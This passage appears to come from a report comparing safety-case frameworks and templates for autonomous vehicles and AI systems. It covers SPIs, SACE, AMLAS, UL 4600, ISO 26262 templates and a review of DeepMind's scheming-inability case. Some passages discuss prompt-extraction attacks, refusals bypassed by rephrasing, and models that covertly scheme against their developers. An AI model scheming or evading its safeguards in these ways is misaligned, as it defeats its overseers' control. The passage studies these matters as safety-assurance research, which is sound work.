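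Ratiu and colleagues acknowledge that a claim can be false while its SPI is satisfied, that a large safety case has more claims than anyone can monitor, and that a warning may come too late. They propose "meta-SPIs", which monitor the other SPIs. One goes off when an accident happens without any earlier warning from the lower-level SPIs. Another goes off when new breaches arrive before the team has finished analysing the old ones, and a third when a remedy fails to prevent the same breach from recurring. These are sensible alarms, but the first goes off only after an accident, when someone may already have been hurt. Ratiu and colleagues had not yet tried meta-SPIs on a real fleet.

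### Live and dynamic safety cases

Wagner and Carlan want SPIs to form part of a "live" safety case, in which claims link to the latest test results and fleet data, and software identifies which claims a change affects. This would help when a team retrains the sensor but leaves the old trial report in place. But if the link automatically replaces the old report with the new one, the case could look up to date even if nobody has read the new report. When a link changes, the software should mark the claim that relies on it as unsupported until a named person has checked the new evidence.

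NASA's Ames Research Center has worked on a related idea, the dynamic assurance case, which uses measurements from operation to check that the risk is still at the approved level. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) contrasts this with the traditional view that an argument that needs updating after the system enters service was invalid to begin with. That view gives a team a reason not to update its case.

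In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) are mainly concerned with practical drift, in which operators relax a safeguard to get more work done, nothing bad happens, and they relax another. The site manager's adjustment to the guard is similar. Their example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway using a camera and a neural network, and all the figures in it are illustrative.

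| Situation | Estimated chance of running off the side, per taxi operation |
|---|---|
| As approved | 1.6 in 100,000 |
| The system waits longer before disengaging the neural network | 2.4 in 100,000 |
| Emergency braking also starts later | 24 in 100,000 |

The first change raises the risk by 50% but leaves it in the same official category, so a reviewer who saw only the category would miss the increase. The second change takes the risk past the approved limit. Even then, there is a nearly 80% chance that 1,000 taxi operations would pass without an accident, so the operators could easily conclude that both changes were harmless.

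The calculation may make the first change look safer than it was. Before launch, the safeguard that disengages the network worked in 24 of 32 tests. After the operators relaxed it, it met the original requirement in 6 of 10 operations. Denney and Pai combine the two sets and get 71 per cent, only slightly below the original 75. But the 32 tests were of the safeguard before the change. Only the ten later operations are evidence about the safeguard now in use, and they give 60 per cent, though ten is a small number. The site's team would make the same mistake if it averaged a sensor's results from before and after retraining.

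Denney and colleagues also outline what to do with the result. If the risk has risen but is still below the limit, the operator can improve the safeguards or, in some cases, accept the increase. If the risk has passed the limit, the usual instruction is to stop operating. If the risk has risen even though no known cause or safeguard has got worse, the design is incomplete, which probably means the analysts missed something.

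More recent work tries to update confidence while the system is running. According to *CUBICS* (2026), monitors typically report whether the system has broken a limit but not how confident anyone can be about its failure rate. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) divides confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Ten video frames without a breach give 10/12 belief and 2/12 uncertainty, while three breaches in ten frames give 7/12 belief, 3/12 disbelief and 2/12 uncertainty. The method then combines this result with the earlier confidence in the claim and deducts an immediate penalty for any breach, so confidence falls quickly and recovers slowly.

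The test used a simulated car that looks for traffic cones. Belief dropped when the car missed several cones, as intended, and some uncertainty remained after a short night-time run because it had produced too little evidence. But the simulator provides the position of every cone, information a real vehicle would not have. The counting rule also has two weaknesses that would matter on the site. A frame counts as a breach only if the car misses at least half the cones in range, so missing one in three counts as a success. A frame with no cones also counts as a success, so if the same rule were used for pedestrians, confidence in a vehicle could rise while it drove around an empty site.

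### Positive trust balance

This monitoring can change the decision to launch as well as what happens afterwards. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) start from the problem that only large-scale use can show with high confidence that a self-driving car is safe enough, but nobody can justify large-scale use without that confidence.

Rare events make the problem worse. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of unusual event, each of which a car meets once in 100 million miles. Together they come up about once every 100,000 miles. In a road test of 10 million miles, the car would meet about 95 of them. Even if the engineers then dealt perfectly with all 95, the car would still meet one that never came up in the test about every 110,000 miles.

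Koopman and Wagner therefore propose launching on a reasonable expectation of safety, supported by four things:

- as much analysis, simulation and testing as is reasonably practicable
- rigorous engineering that follows established standards
- feedback from operation, including SPIs and a response to every incident and near miss
- a strong and open safety culture

They do not offer this as an excuse for a poor product. A company is not following the approach if it sets low targets because it expects later updates to fix the bugs, or if it waits for several fatal crashes before acting. But they acknowledge that the possible outcomes at launch include unacceptable ones.

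That admission strengthens Eriksson's complaint that driverless vehicles make the public subjects of an experiment. People who cross the road in front of the car help to resolve the uncertainty without having agreed to. Feedback protects people who meet the car later, but it may come too late for the first person the car fails to detect. Koopman and Wagner partly answer this complaint by arguing that if near misses are much more common than crashes, engineers who fix the causes of near misses can gain confidence faster than losses mount up, though they add that bad luck is always possible.

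Launching may still be right despite the objection, because waiting also harms people if the cars would be safer than human drivers, and no amount of testing would remove all the uncertainty. But the objection does show that the four supports are incomplete, since they all depend mainly on the developer, which also gains from an early launch. In a medical trial, volunteers consent and an independent committee can often recommend stopping. The nearest equivalent on the site would be to run two vehicles in staff-only areas first, tell the staff what the sensor may miss, and let them ask for other duties. Someone outside the project would have the power to stop the vehicles at thresholds set before launch.

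Even then, results from staff would be weak evidence about visitors, who may wear dark coats and crouch to take photographs. Volunteers could imitate these visitors on a closed road, but the first real visitors would still face more uncertainty than later ones. The duty holder should know this before signing.

### What upkeep costs and what to ask

The approach is only as good as the monitoring, which takes a lot of work. Even Wagner and Carlan, who work for Edge Case Research, a company with its own catalogue of SPIs and tools for live safety cases, call it time-consuming and challenging. If a program picks out 1,000 encounters a day on the site and a person needs 30 seconds to check each, checking them all takes more than eight hours a day, which is over one full-time job for 20 vehicles.

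Cutting the budget for checks can also make the vehicles look safer. If the operator checks half as many encounters, it will find about half as many cases where a vehicle missed a person, and the weekly count will fall further below its limit. The indicator should therefore be the rate of missed people per 1,000 encounters checked, with a minimum number of checks.

An assessor can find out a good deal about upkeep by asking for particulars:

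- Which changes on the site would make this case out of date, and who would notice them?
- After the last update, which claims did the team recheck, and which old reports did it withdraw?
- Which safeguards have the operators relaxed since approval, and who agreed to it?
- How does the team find people whom the sensor missed?
- How long does it take to act on a breach, and how many people do the vehicles meet in that time?
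- Who can stop the fleet on a Sunday without asking the manager responsible for deliveries?
- How many hours a week does each indicator take, and who pays for them after the supplier's contract ends?
- What will the operator do with the vehicles if it can no longer afford the checks?

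## How do the main frameworks compare?

The best-known frameworks for autonomous systems serve different purposes. UL 4600 is a standard, so a company can claim to conform to it and an assessor can check the claim. SACE and AMLAS, both from the University of York, are methods that set out a series of activities and supply argument patterns to fill in along the way. Adelard's report and Chowdhury's thesis contain templates. The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework combines a template for the upper part of a case with processes, checklists and indicators, though its publisher has released only some of these. A team can use several frameworks on one vehicle. For example, UL 4600 requires a safety case, but the team has to find an outline for it elsewhere.

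### The Adelard templates

Adelard's top-level argument covers the requirements, entry into service and later operation. Bloomfield and colleagues liken this to the three-part safety case common in British defence, in which Part 1 contains the requirements, Part 2 argues that the design is safe, and Part 3 argues that the system stays safe in service.

The requirements template has three branches because requirements have to be well-defined, valid and complete. "The sensor detects an upright adult at 7.5 metres" is well-defined because a team can test it, but it is not valid for wet grass, where the vehicle needs 10.8 metres to stop. The set is incomplete if no requirement protects a mechanic working underneath a vehicle.

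The monitor template includes three kinds of guard, which watch the surroundings, the system's health and the system's behaviour. On the site, these might be a light meter, a check that the camera is still sending fresh images, and a check that the vehicle is not speeding up towards an obstacle.

The team supplies most of the detail: a description of the vehicle and the site, the risk criteria, the side claims and the evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that the team also needs expertise in risk management and machine learning. Someone has to translate a statistical confidence measure into a risk that the duty holder can judge.

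### SACE for whole systems

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes eight stages that run alongside a project's ordinary safety work. At the end of each stage, the team fills in an argument pattern in GSN.

| Stage | What the site's team might produce |
|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | A model of the site, its weather and its people, with the situations the vehicles will meet |
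| 2. Hazardous scenarios | A list of decisions that could hurt somebody, such as setting off while a visitor crouches in front |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Rules for safe operation, such as a top speed and the conditions for stopping |
| 4. Safety requirements | Detection at 7.5 metres, and a limit on the time before the brakes act |
| 5. Design | Reasons to expect that the sensor, guard and brakes can meet the requirements |
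| 6. Hazardous failures | Failures that this design makes possible, such as low sun blinding the sensor and the guard |
| 7. Operation outside the context | A plan for fog, breakdowns and manual driving |
| 8. Verification | Trial results, with reasons for relying on those trials |

SACE's top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. SACE divides this claim into operation inside and outside the intended conditions, whereas Adelard divides its argument by time. A vehicle may be outside those conditions deliberately, as when a mechanic drives it manually, or unexpectedly, as when fog arrives earlier than forecast. The team has to show that the vehicle recognises the boundary, crosses it safely in both directions and keeps the risk low while outside. A vehicle that has stopped for fog must also restart safely when the fog lifts, even if someone is leaning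 against it, and this return is easy to overlook.

Within the intended conditions, SACE applies one pattern at every level of the design. For each safety requirement, the team must provide direct evidence, pass the requirement down to the next level, or both. The team must also justify the requirements, the design and the handling of possible failures at that level. This pattern is close to the four questions in the York software patterns that researchers tried on the Wildcat.

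Small black squares in the diagrams mark where the team has to add a separate argument for confidence. One is beside the list of hazardous scenarios, so the team also has to argue that its search for such scenarios was good enough.

SACE requires users to bring their own definition of "sufficiently safe" and an existing safety process. It covers one system at a time, including how that system interacts with others, but not the extra problems that arise when systems collaborate. It would be little help if the site's 20 vehicles began to share sensor data and one faulty camera gave the others bad data.

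The more serious gap in SACE is that its top claim covers the system's whole operational life, while its guidance covers only work done before deployment. A team that followed only SACE would have no activities to support the claim once the system was in service. Version 1.1, issued in July 2026, mainly revised the verification stage and did not close this gap. Hawkins and colleagues say they still plan case studies with fuller examples.

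### AMLAS for machine-learning components

SACE leaves machine-learning components to AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems), which York published in 2021. According to Wagner and Carlan, AMLAS patterns are used to argue that a component meets the safety requirements allocated to it. AMLAS has six stages: scope, model requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. For the site's sensor, the team would specify what the training images must contain and why, then test the trained model on images its developers had not used.

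AMLAS starts from the requirements that the system's designers have set, so a good AMLAS case strongly supports the sensor claim but only partly supports the top claim.

AMLAS has at least one substantial published use. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg and colleagues (2023) applied it to the machine-learning component of a pedestrian emergency braking system and published the complete safety case. This is close to the site's problem, but the system ran only in a simulator. The study therefore shows that a team can complete the method, but not how such a case holds up on a road.

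### UL 4600

The third edition of UL 4600, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), was the latest as of mid-2026. It covers vehicles that operate without human supervision, either alone or in teams such as platoons (lines of vehicles that travel together). This edition added autonomous trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

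A company that follows the standard must write a safety case made up of claims. Much of the standard's guidance comes as prompts, which Wagner and Carlan sum up as "Have you considered this?" The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), contained extensive lists of prompts for light road vehicles. Many would also suit other ground vehicles, but UL did not try to separate these from the rest, so the site's team would have to do it. The team could skip a prompt about motorways but would need to think carefully before skipping one about people who ignore the rules.

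Prompts and templates complement each other. A long list of prompts from another source can remind a team of something missing from the template, such as shaded loading bays. But a list has no structure, so a team can consider 500 subjects without connecting them into an argument.

The standard also requires an independent assessor. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's main contributors, explains that the assessor can work for the company and mainly audits completeness and traceability. On the site, an assessor could confirm that every claim cites a report that exists and still miss that the trials included no visitors. Conformity with UL 4600 is therefore better evidence that a company has addressed the required topics than that its argument is sound.

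### The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework

Wagner and Carlan built this framework around UL 4600 and several other standards. Its top claim is that the autonomous driver, meaning the system that replaces the human one, is safe enough for the conditions in which it will operate. Three pillars support the claim:

- Live It Right: the organisations that build and operate the vehicle have a strong safety culture and do not set themselves easy targets.
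- Engineer It Right: the developer followed recognised standards for finding hazards, reducing them and checking the result.
- Operate It Right: the safeguards that depend on people, such as maintenance and restricted routes, are in place, and failures in service are no more frequent than the developer expected.

Neither SACE nor Adelard's top-level argument has a separate branch for the organisation. On the site, that branch would be the natural place to address the possibility that a manager has the guard adjusted to avoid unnecessary stops.

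A fault tree with numbers in it links the engineering pillar to the operating one. The team first uses the tree as a risk budget. Suppose the site's budget allows four encounters a year in which the sensor misses a person and the guard then fails to stop the vehicle. If the sensor misses 1 person in 1,000 and the guard fails on 1 in 100 of those misses, 365,000 encounters a year would produce 3.65 such events, just inside the budget. If monitoring then finds that the sensor misses 2 in 1,000, the forecast rises to 7.3, and the team can see which branch is responsible.

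The forecast also depends on the tree's structure. A tree that models the sensor and the guard as independent would leave out the failures they share in low sun, so shared causes need their own branches from the start.

The framework comes from Wagner and Carlan's employer, Edge Case Research, a company that works for vehicle developers and reviewed the safety case framework of Uber's self-driving unit. Its staff have the advantage of having seen how real companies build their cases, but the framework's commercial origin also limits what others can check. Wagner and Carlan published the first nine levels of the argument because they think safety should not be a competitive advantage, but they do not intend to publish the templates for the supporting documents. A team can copy the upper claims for free but must work out for itself what a good hazard analysis or test report looks like.

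Wagner and Carlan also compare their framework with those of other developers. For example, they assign each of the truck company Aurora's five main claims to one of their own three pillars. They conclude that their framework covers the others' claims. Matching headings is weak evidence of this, because two companies can make the same claim but require very different evidence for it. In 2024 the framework did not yet cover cybersecurity and had not yet been applied to particular uses and types of system.

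### Templates built from ISO 26262

Chowdhury starts from a standard and converts its clauses into claims. His "Flip-It" rule reverses a sequence of steps and works when each step depends on the one before. He uses a "Conjunctive" rule for clauses that require several independent things.

Chowdhury's main example is the clause on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), a grade from A to D that determines how rigorously engineers must develop a part. The clause requires them to grade each hazardous event by estimating how severe the harm could be, how often people are exposed to the situation, and how easily somebody could avoid the harm. All three estimates are necessary, but their order doesn't matter, so the claim "The ASIL is determined correctly" goes at the top, with a claim for each estimate side by side beneath it. The rule applied to 192 of the 519 requirements he examined.

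Suppose the site's brake controller could ignore an order to stop. The harm could be fatal and the vehicles meet people all day, so severity and exposure both get the highest class. The grade then depends entirely on whether people can avoid the harm:

| Who is in front of the vehicle | How easily they could avoid it | ASIL |
|---|---|---|
| Trained staff who watch the vehicles | Simply | B |
| Staff busy with other work | Normally | C |
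| Visitors who do not know that nobody is driving | With difficulty or not at all | D |

If the team forgets the visitors, it will develop the brake controller to grade B or C when the controller needs D. The template helps because it gives avoiding harm its own claim, which a reviewer can challenge. But the three claims do not quite guarantee the one above, because all three estimates could be right and an engineer could still read the wrong cell of the standard's table. The step therefore needs a side claim that somebody has checked the result.

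Five of the six main claims in Chowdhury's template come from ISO 26262. He also added a sixth that the standard lacks, which is that people operate the system within its assumptions. That claim would cover the fence that keeps children off the site.

He worked from the 2011 edition, but Wagner and Carlan cite the 2018 edition, so a team that copies his clause references should check each one against the newer text. The team also needs ISO 21448 (2022) for hazards that involve no malfunction, such as the sensor's failure to recognise a crouching visitor. ISO/PAS 8800, first published in 2024, covers safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

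The newest general guidance is ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles* (2025). It covers design, testing and the period after deployment for vehicles that can drive themselves in some conditions, whether or not a person must be ready to take over. It exempts systems that were already in operation or development when it was published in April 2025. By December 2025, ISO had marked the document for revision, so a template based on the current edition may need rework soon. This is another reason to record the edition beside every claim that comes from a standard.

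### When developers discover abilities after training

The site's engineers decided what the sensor was for before they trained it, whereas developers of a general-purpose language model train it on a simple task, such as predicting the next word, and then test it to find out what it can do. Lee and colleagues add that the model's behaviour can change with the wording of a request, further training or access to a new tool.

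For a vehicle on a site, the team usually lists the hazards, sets requirements, builds the vehicle and then tests it. With a general model, however, a test can reveal a hazard nobody had listed, and the developer then has to reopen claims it thought were settled. The developer also has to specify the model's version, tools and users in each claim, because evidence about a model that can only read documents does not cover the same model once it can send emails.

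Lee and colleagues propose a pattern for this situation. The developer restricts what the model can reach, explains and fixes each risk that testing reveals, measures how often that risk still occurs, and keeps searching for others. For example, if testers find that users can extract a model's hidden instructions, the developer adds a filter and then measures how many attempts still succeed. The search is the weak point, because a low rate for a known risk is no evidence about an unknown one, and the pattern has no rule for deciding when testers have looked hard enough.

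They also distinguish between limits that developers impose from outside and limits within the model. A model cannot send data out without a network connection, whatever it has learned, but one trained to refuse a request may comply when somebody rephrases it. A claim that relies on refusal therefore needs testing by people trying to defeat it.

The cyber inability template from the UK AI Security Institute, by Goemans and colleagues (2024), supports a single claim, that a model's hacking abilities do not pose an unacceptable risk. Developers describe how an attacker might use the model, choose test tasks that represent each kind of attack, define how to run the tests, and connect the results to the claim in CAE. The template spells out the inference from a poor test score to a low risk of harm, which developers often leave to the reader. That inference fails if the testers did not bring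 out the model's full ability. If they find that the model can do the harm, the developer has to argue from controls instead of inability.

York's BIG argument (2025), short for Balanced, Integrated and Grounded, is much broader. It covers safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness, and applies to both narrow and general systems. On the site, it would also cover whether it is fair that half of the people the sensor misses are visitors, who gain nothing from the deliveries. That question is outside SACE's scope.

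### The CSIRO template and its tender study

Lee and colleagues published their template at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, in January 2026. They had reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and related arguments and found three common gaps. Many comparisons had no clear threshold, many authors did not state how good the evidence had to be, and at most a tenth of the studies connected claims to monitoring in service. Their template therefore requires every user to name the threshold or the system used for comparison, the quality criteria for evidence, and the changes that would require the team to recheck the case.

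The team tried its framework on a pilot system for evaluating government tenders, which are suppliers' bids for contracts. Two people normally score each bid, but in the pilot GPT-4o replaced one of them, using the bid and the scoring rules without training on past decisions. Because no bid has a known correct score, the team claimed only that a person and the AI together are at least as safe, fair and reliable as two people.

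In a trial with 200 synthetic tenders, the inconsistency rate was 3.0 per cent for two people and 2.8 per cent for a person with the AI. Lee and colleagues conclude that an agency can safely use the system alongside the human process or to replace part of it.

The figures do not support such a broad conclusion. If the rates are simple shares of 200 tenders, chance alone could move the difference between them by about three percentage points in either direction, so the new process might be noticeably worse than the old one. The 5 per cent threshold does not rule this out, because the team applied it to the 2.8 per cent rate, not to the difference between the two rates. A system with an inconsistency rate of 4.9 per cent would also pass, although it would disagree far more often than two people do.

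Consistency is also a poor substitute for fairness. If the person and the AI both favour bids written in polished English, they will agree but treat some suppliers unfairly. Lee and colleagues define the risk in nine dimensions, including fairness, security and privacy, but they report numerical results only for inconsistency.

The study shows that a team can use the template to choose an argument and explain its choice. It also shows how a tidy structure can make thin evidence look sufficient. The claim, the threshold and the result are all in the right places, and a reader has to compare them to see that they concern different questions.

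### The frameworks on the four tests

In the table below, "use" means somebody has applied the framework to a system and published the result. "Evaluation" means its authors have reported feedback from other people. "Reading" means the judgement is based on the framework's text or a published description of it.

| Framework | Guidance | Communication | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adelard templates | Strength: explain the issues behind each claim (reading) | Strength: a wide audience received them well (evaluation) | Gap: the diagrams omit many side claims (reading) | Strength: include test results for learned sensors (reading) |
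| SACE | Strength: sets out 31 activities in order (reading) | Gap: leaves "sufficiently safe" for others to define (reading) | Strength: covers operation outside the intended conditions (reading) | Gap: fuller worked examples are still to come (reading) |
| AMLAS | Strength: a team completed a published case with it (use) | Gap: a component's results do not show who may be hurt (reading) | Gap: does not show that the whole vehicle is safe (reading) | Strength, in simulation only: the team produced the evidence (use) |
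| UL 4600 | Strength: long lists of subjects to consider (reading) | Gap: clarity depends on how each company writes its case (reading) | Gap: the assessor mainly checks completeness and traceability (reading) | Strength: SPIs check claims against events in service (reading) |
| Open Autonomy | Gap: templates for supporting documents are unpublished (reading) | Strength: aims to give engineers and insurers one view of the risk (reading) | Strength: includes the organisation and its operations (reading) | Gap: had yet to show results from particular systems in 2024 (reading) |
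| ISO 26262 templates | Strength: a criterion exposed a flaw in a sample update program (use) | Gap: claims follow the standard's clauses and vocabulary (reading) | Gap: can omit hazards that involve no malfunction (reading) | Strength: name the documents and what each must contain (reading) |
| Cyber inability template | Strength: leads from a type of attack to a test (reading) | Strength: the claim concerns one recognisable harm (reading) | Gap: collapses if tests find the ability (reading) | Gap: poor testing can look like poor ability (reading) |
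| BIG argument | Gap: too general to use without more detailed patterns (reading) | Strength: brings trade-offs with fairness and privacy into view (reading) | Strength: joins social and technical reasons (reading) | Gap: fairness is harder to measure than a miss rate (reading) |
| CSIRO template | Strength: helped a team choose between types of argument (use) | Strength: compared the system with a familiar human process (use) | Gap: agreement did not show that decisions were right (use) | Strength, on synthetic data only: the team ran the comparison (use) |

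Twenty-eight of the table's 36 entries are based only on reading the frameworks, and the single "evaluation" is Adelard's own account of the feedback it received, so the table can't be used to rank them. The gaps it lists are more reliable than the strengths because readers can check them in the text. For example, they can confirm that SACE leaves out work after deployment. But a list of 31 activities is a strength only if engineers who follow it find hazards they would otherwise have missed, and reading the list can't establish that.

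### Choosing and combining frameworks

For a new vehicle with no safety case, SACE is the best starting point because it sets out the steps in order. A British defence project might begin with Adelard's templates, since the duty holder expects their layout. AMLAS suits a supplier that makes only the sensor. The ISO 26262 templates suit conventional car electronics, such as brake controllers, where engineers understand the failures well and customers expect conformity. The prompts in UL 4600 help a company check a nearly finished case for omissions. The Open Autonomy framework is most useful to a firm that will also operate its vehicles, because a third of its argument concerns operation.

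For general AI, the cyber inability template suits a developer whose model performs badly in thorough tests of hacking ability. The CSIRO template suits an office that wants to compare an AI system with existing human work, as long as it also tests whether the decisions are right. The BIG argument is helpful when an organisation is still deciding which harms its case should cover.

No single framework covers the site, but a combination could. The team could use Adelard's top-level argument, with SACE supporting the claim that the vehicles are safe when they enter service. Adelard's adaptation template would support the claim that they will stay safe, which would fill the largest gap in SACE. AMLAS would support the sensor claim, Adelard's monitor template would support the guard claim, and an ISO 26262 template would support the stopping claim. The team would need to choose one notation,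 since Adelard uses CAE and the others use GSN. If it converts Adelard's diagrams to GSN, it should take care to keep the side claims, which have no exact counterpart among the main GSN elements.

Mistakes are most likely where two parts of the case meet. Wagner and Carlan recommend giving each part an interface, a short statement of what it assumes and what it guarantees. For the site, the interfaces might look like this:

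| Part of the case | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Clean lens, daylight | Detects an upright adult at 7.5 metres |
| Guard | Accurate light meter | Orders a stop when the light is too low |
| Brakes | Dry surface, speed of up to 5 metres per second | The vehicle stops within 7.5 metres of detecting somebody |
| Whole vehicle | The three guarantees above, and a fence that keeps children out | Acceptable safety around pedestrians on the site's roads and grass |

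The brakes need a dry surface, but the vehicles cross grass, and nothing in the table ensures that the grass is dry. Three specialists could write and review the first three rows separately without noticing this problem. The team can add a rain sensor to the guard, lower the speed on grass or keep the vehicles on the roads in wet weather. Whichever it chooses, one person has to be responsible for the bottom row and check it against the others whenever somebody changes a part.

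## How can a template be tested?

Reading a framework can reveal a gap, such as SACE's lack of guidance on work after deployment, but it can't show whether teams that use the framework build safer vehicles. To find that out, researchers have to observe those teams at work and compare them with teams that use something else. Very few have done this, either for templates or for safety cases in general.

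### Do safety cases work?

In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) looked for research on whether safety cases make systems safer and found little. All three work at the University of York, and Hawkins is the lead author of the York patterns and SACE, so they had no obvious reason to understate the evidence. They also found very few reports of patterns being reused, particularly between organisations, mainly because so few people publish their experiences. Patterns may be used more widely than the literature suggests, but others can't learn from unreported uses.

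A 2017 report for NASA by David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill collected the claims that people make for assurance cases. Two years earlier, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015), in *Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases With Applications to Aviation*, had described 12 uses of such cases in a range of fields. Habli and colleagues list the seven claims from the 2017 report. According to these claims, assurance cases:

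- succeed where they are suitable
- are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone
- allocate responsibility better than earlier practice did
- organise information more effectively than conventional methods
- deal with modern problems of certification
- offer an efficient route to certification compared with other approaches
- give a practical and robust way to establish due diligence.

The evidence for these claims comes from a literature review and from interviews about people's own experience. The literature contained very little systematic testing. The first claim is also almost impossible to disprove, because anyone can explain a failure by saying the project was unsuitable.

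Safety cases may help even if the evidence that they do is weak. But a team that spends 90 days on a safety case cannot spend those days on trials, so it matters whether the case is a better use of the time than, say, following a detailed standard. Habli and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare rival accounts of how safety cases affect engineers' work. They see no point in testing whether safety cases have any effect, because producing one at least costs money.

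Habli and colleagues sketch a study of aircraft software that would compare a safety case in GSN, a detailed hazard log, and the documents that the aviation software standard DO-178C requires. Researchers would first survey, interview and observe the engineers to find out how well they understood the software's contribution to hazards. They would then count software-related safety events over five years. Habli and colleagues suggest that a more rigorous argument might make little difference to wheel-brake software in a piloted airliner but reduce the number of events for software that taxis an unmanned aircraft. If they are right, a good result for a template on a brake controller would be little evidence of its value for a learned sensor.

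Such a study would be expensive, and they doubt that industry would pay for it. They think it is more practical to observe a real project in its normal setting. An invented example can explain a method, but in their view it provides no evidence about how the method performs elsewhere.

### Chowdhury's procedure and the coffee cup

Chowdhury turned his twelve criteria into a procedure for checking a finished case. For each criterion, the evaluator checks particular parts of the case against written rules, lists the errors, recommends a response to each and grades its urgency. Correcting a wrong shape in a GSN diagram is "highly recommended", for example, while tidying a badly formatted label is only "recommended". Experts in the field choose the grades, and Chowdhury accepts that this choice is subjective.

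Both the developer and an outside reviewer go through the criteria. The developer knows the system better, can compare alternative arguments while writing the case, and can leave notes for the reviewer. The reviewer does not share the project team's beliefs and may have seen many other cases, but is unlikely to have time to check everything.

Chowdhury demonstrated the procedure on a safety case for a coffee cup. Taking the developer's part, he checked traceability:

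| What he checked | What he found |
|---|---|
| References from the evidence to documents about processes, people, products, validation and changes | Present |
| Whether the evidence meets the acceptance criteria | It does |
| Links from counter-evidence to a proof | None |
| Links between this version of the case and the previous one | None |
| Whether an argument copied from an ALARP pattern matches the pattern | It does |

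He recommended no action on the references but advised the developer to finish eight unsupported claims. According to a note for the outside reviewer, the version history was in a separate document. None of the recommendations addressed the missing counter-evidence.

The references that passed are placeholders such as "x.y.15", in which x stands for a chapter and y for a section. Placeholders are understandable in a demonstration, but they show how little the rule requires, since a reference can pass even if an outside reviewer could not look it up.

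Chowdhury's robustness check is more useful for testing a template. He imagined three changes to the cup or its case: different dimensions, a new assumption about how people use it, and a new test. Changing the dimensions affected 20 parts of the case. He judged the case robust by comparing it with "mental models" and past experience, not with a second written case. He also counted several unfinished claims as unaffected, although they had no supporting claims or evidence that could change. For the site, a reviewer could imagine that the team retrains the sensor, mark every claim that would have to change, and then repeat the exercise with a rival template.

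### Six reviewers and DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside review of a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm this way, a model would need both stealth on a par with the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and where it is running. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short on DeepMind's tests.

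Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0. DeepMind clarified the top claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft, but was not otherwise much involved. The review had seven steps:

1. The reviewers studied safety cases and the method.
2. Each of them read the case alone and wrote down doubts.
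3. They checked its purpose, scope, notation and logic.
4. They drew up a model of the system, because the case did not include one.
5. They worked out how the system could cause severe harm.
6. They weighed the evidence and looked for counterexamples to the reasoning.
7. They wrote three counter-cases, each attacking a part of the argument that the conclusion depended on.

DeepMind's top claim is that "AI model X" in "deployment Y" could not cause severe harm, even if the model were misaligned. The claim is worded like a template, and the reviewers found that the case did not fully define any of its three main terms.

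| Term | What the case left open | What the reviewers did |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | How much harm counts as severe | Set their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, 100 or more deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident |
| Model X | Whether it includes tools, memory and safeguards | Described a system of 11 components, of which DeepMind had tested one |
| Deployment Y | Whether "internal" means DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees | Warned that exposure to the risk could be high if it means all of Google |

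They also found missing side claims and unanswered defeaters. DeepMind expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors for up to four months, but did not specify any measurable sign that it had expired. This matters because developers are deliberately improving some of the abilities the case assumes the model lacks.

The reviewers' search for counterexamples was more productive than their checks on notation. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm, so a model would need similar skill to cause such harm. Barrett and colleagues point out that a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, and that causing this took no stealth. Their second example, a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million, is weaker because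 the loss was less than half their own threshold for severe harm. Both events were accidents, so they count against the broad top claim more than against a narrower claim about scheming.

Two reviewers weighed the evidence using confirmation theory, which compares how likely a test result would be if a claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. On the site, good results in daylight are about as likely whether or not the sensor works at dusk, so they hardly support a claim about dusk. The two reviewers concluded that DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to claims about the test tasks and weak support to claims about real deployment. They valued the exercise because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but "the outputs were not directly useful". Barrett and colleagues still think the technique is worth trying if time permits.

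The individual readings near the start took far less effort and revealed much more. Together, they raised many of the doubts that the team later developed in detail, and the more experienced reviewers spotted more of them. The team never fully analyzed some good points from this stage, including the objection that the case treats scheming ability as all or nothing. Barrett and colleagues add that if they had been working closely with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information.

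The review does not show how many flaws the team missed, because nobody knew how many the case contained and no second team reviewed it. The reviewers also held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, though they were not sure that DeepMind had used it to make such a decision.

The main lesson for templates is that several of the gaps were in items a template could require: a measurable definition of harm, a drawing of the system's boundary, a list of who will use the system and where, a condition that ends the case's validity, and a side claim for every step. A reviewer can check a template for these in an hour or two, before anyone collects evidence. But requiring these items would not have produced the CrowdStrike example, which came from people trying to prove the case wrong.

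### What CERN's safety case cost and found

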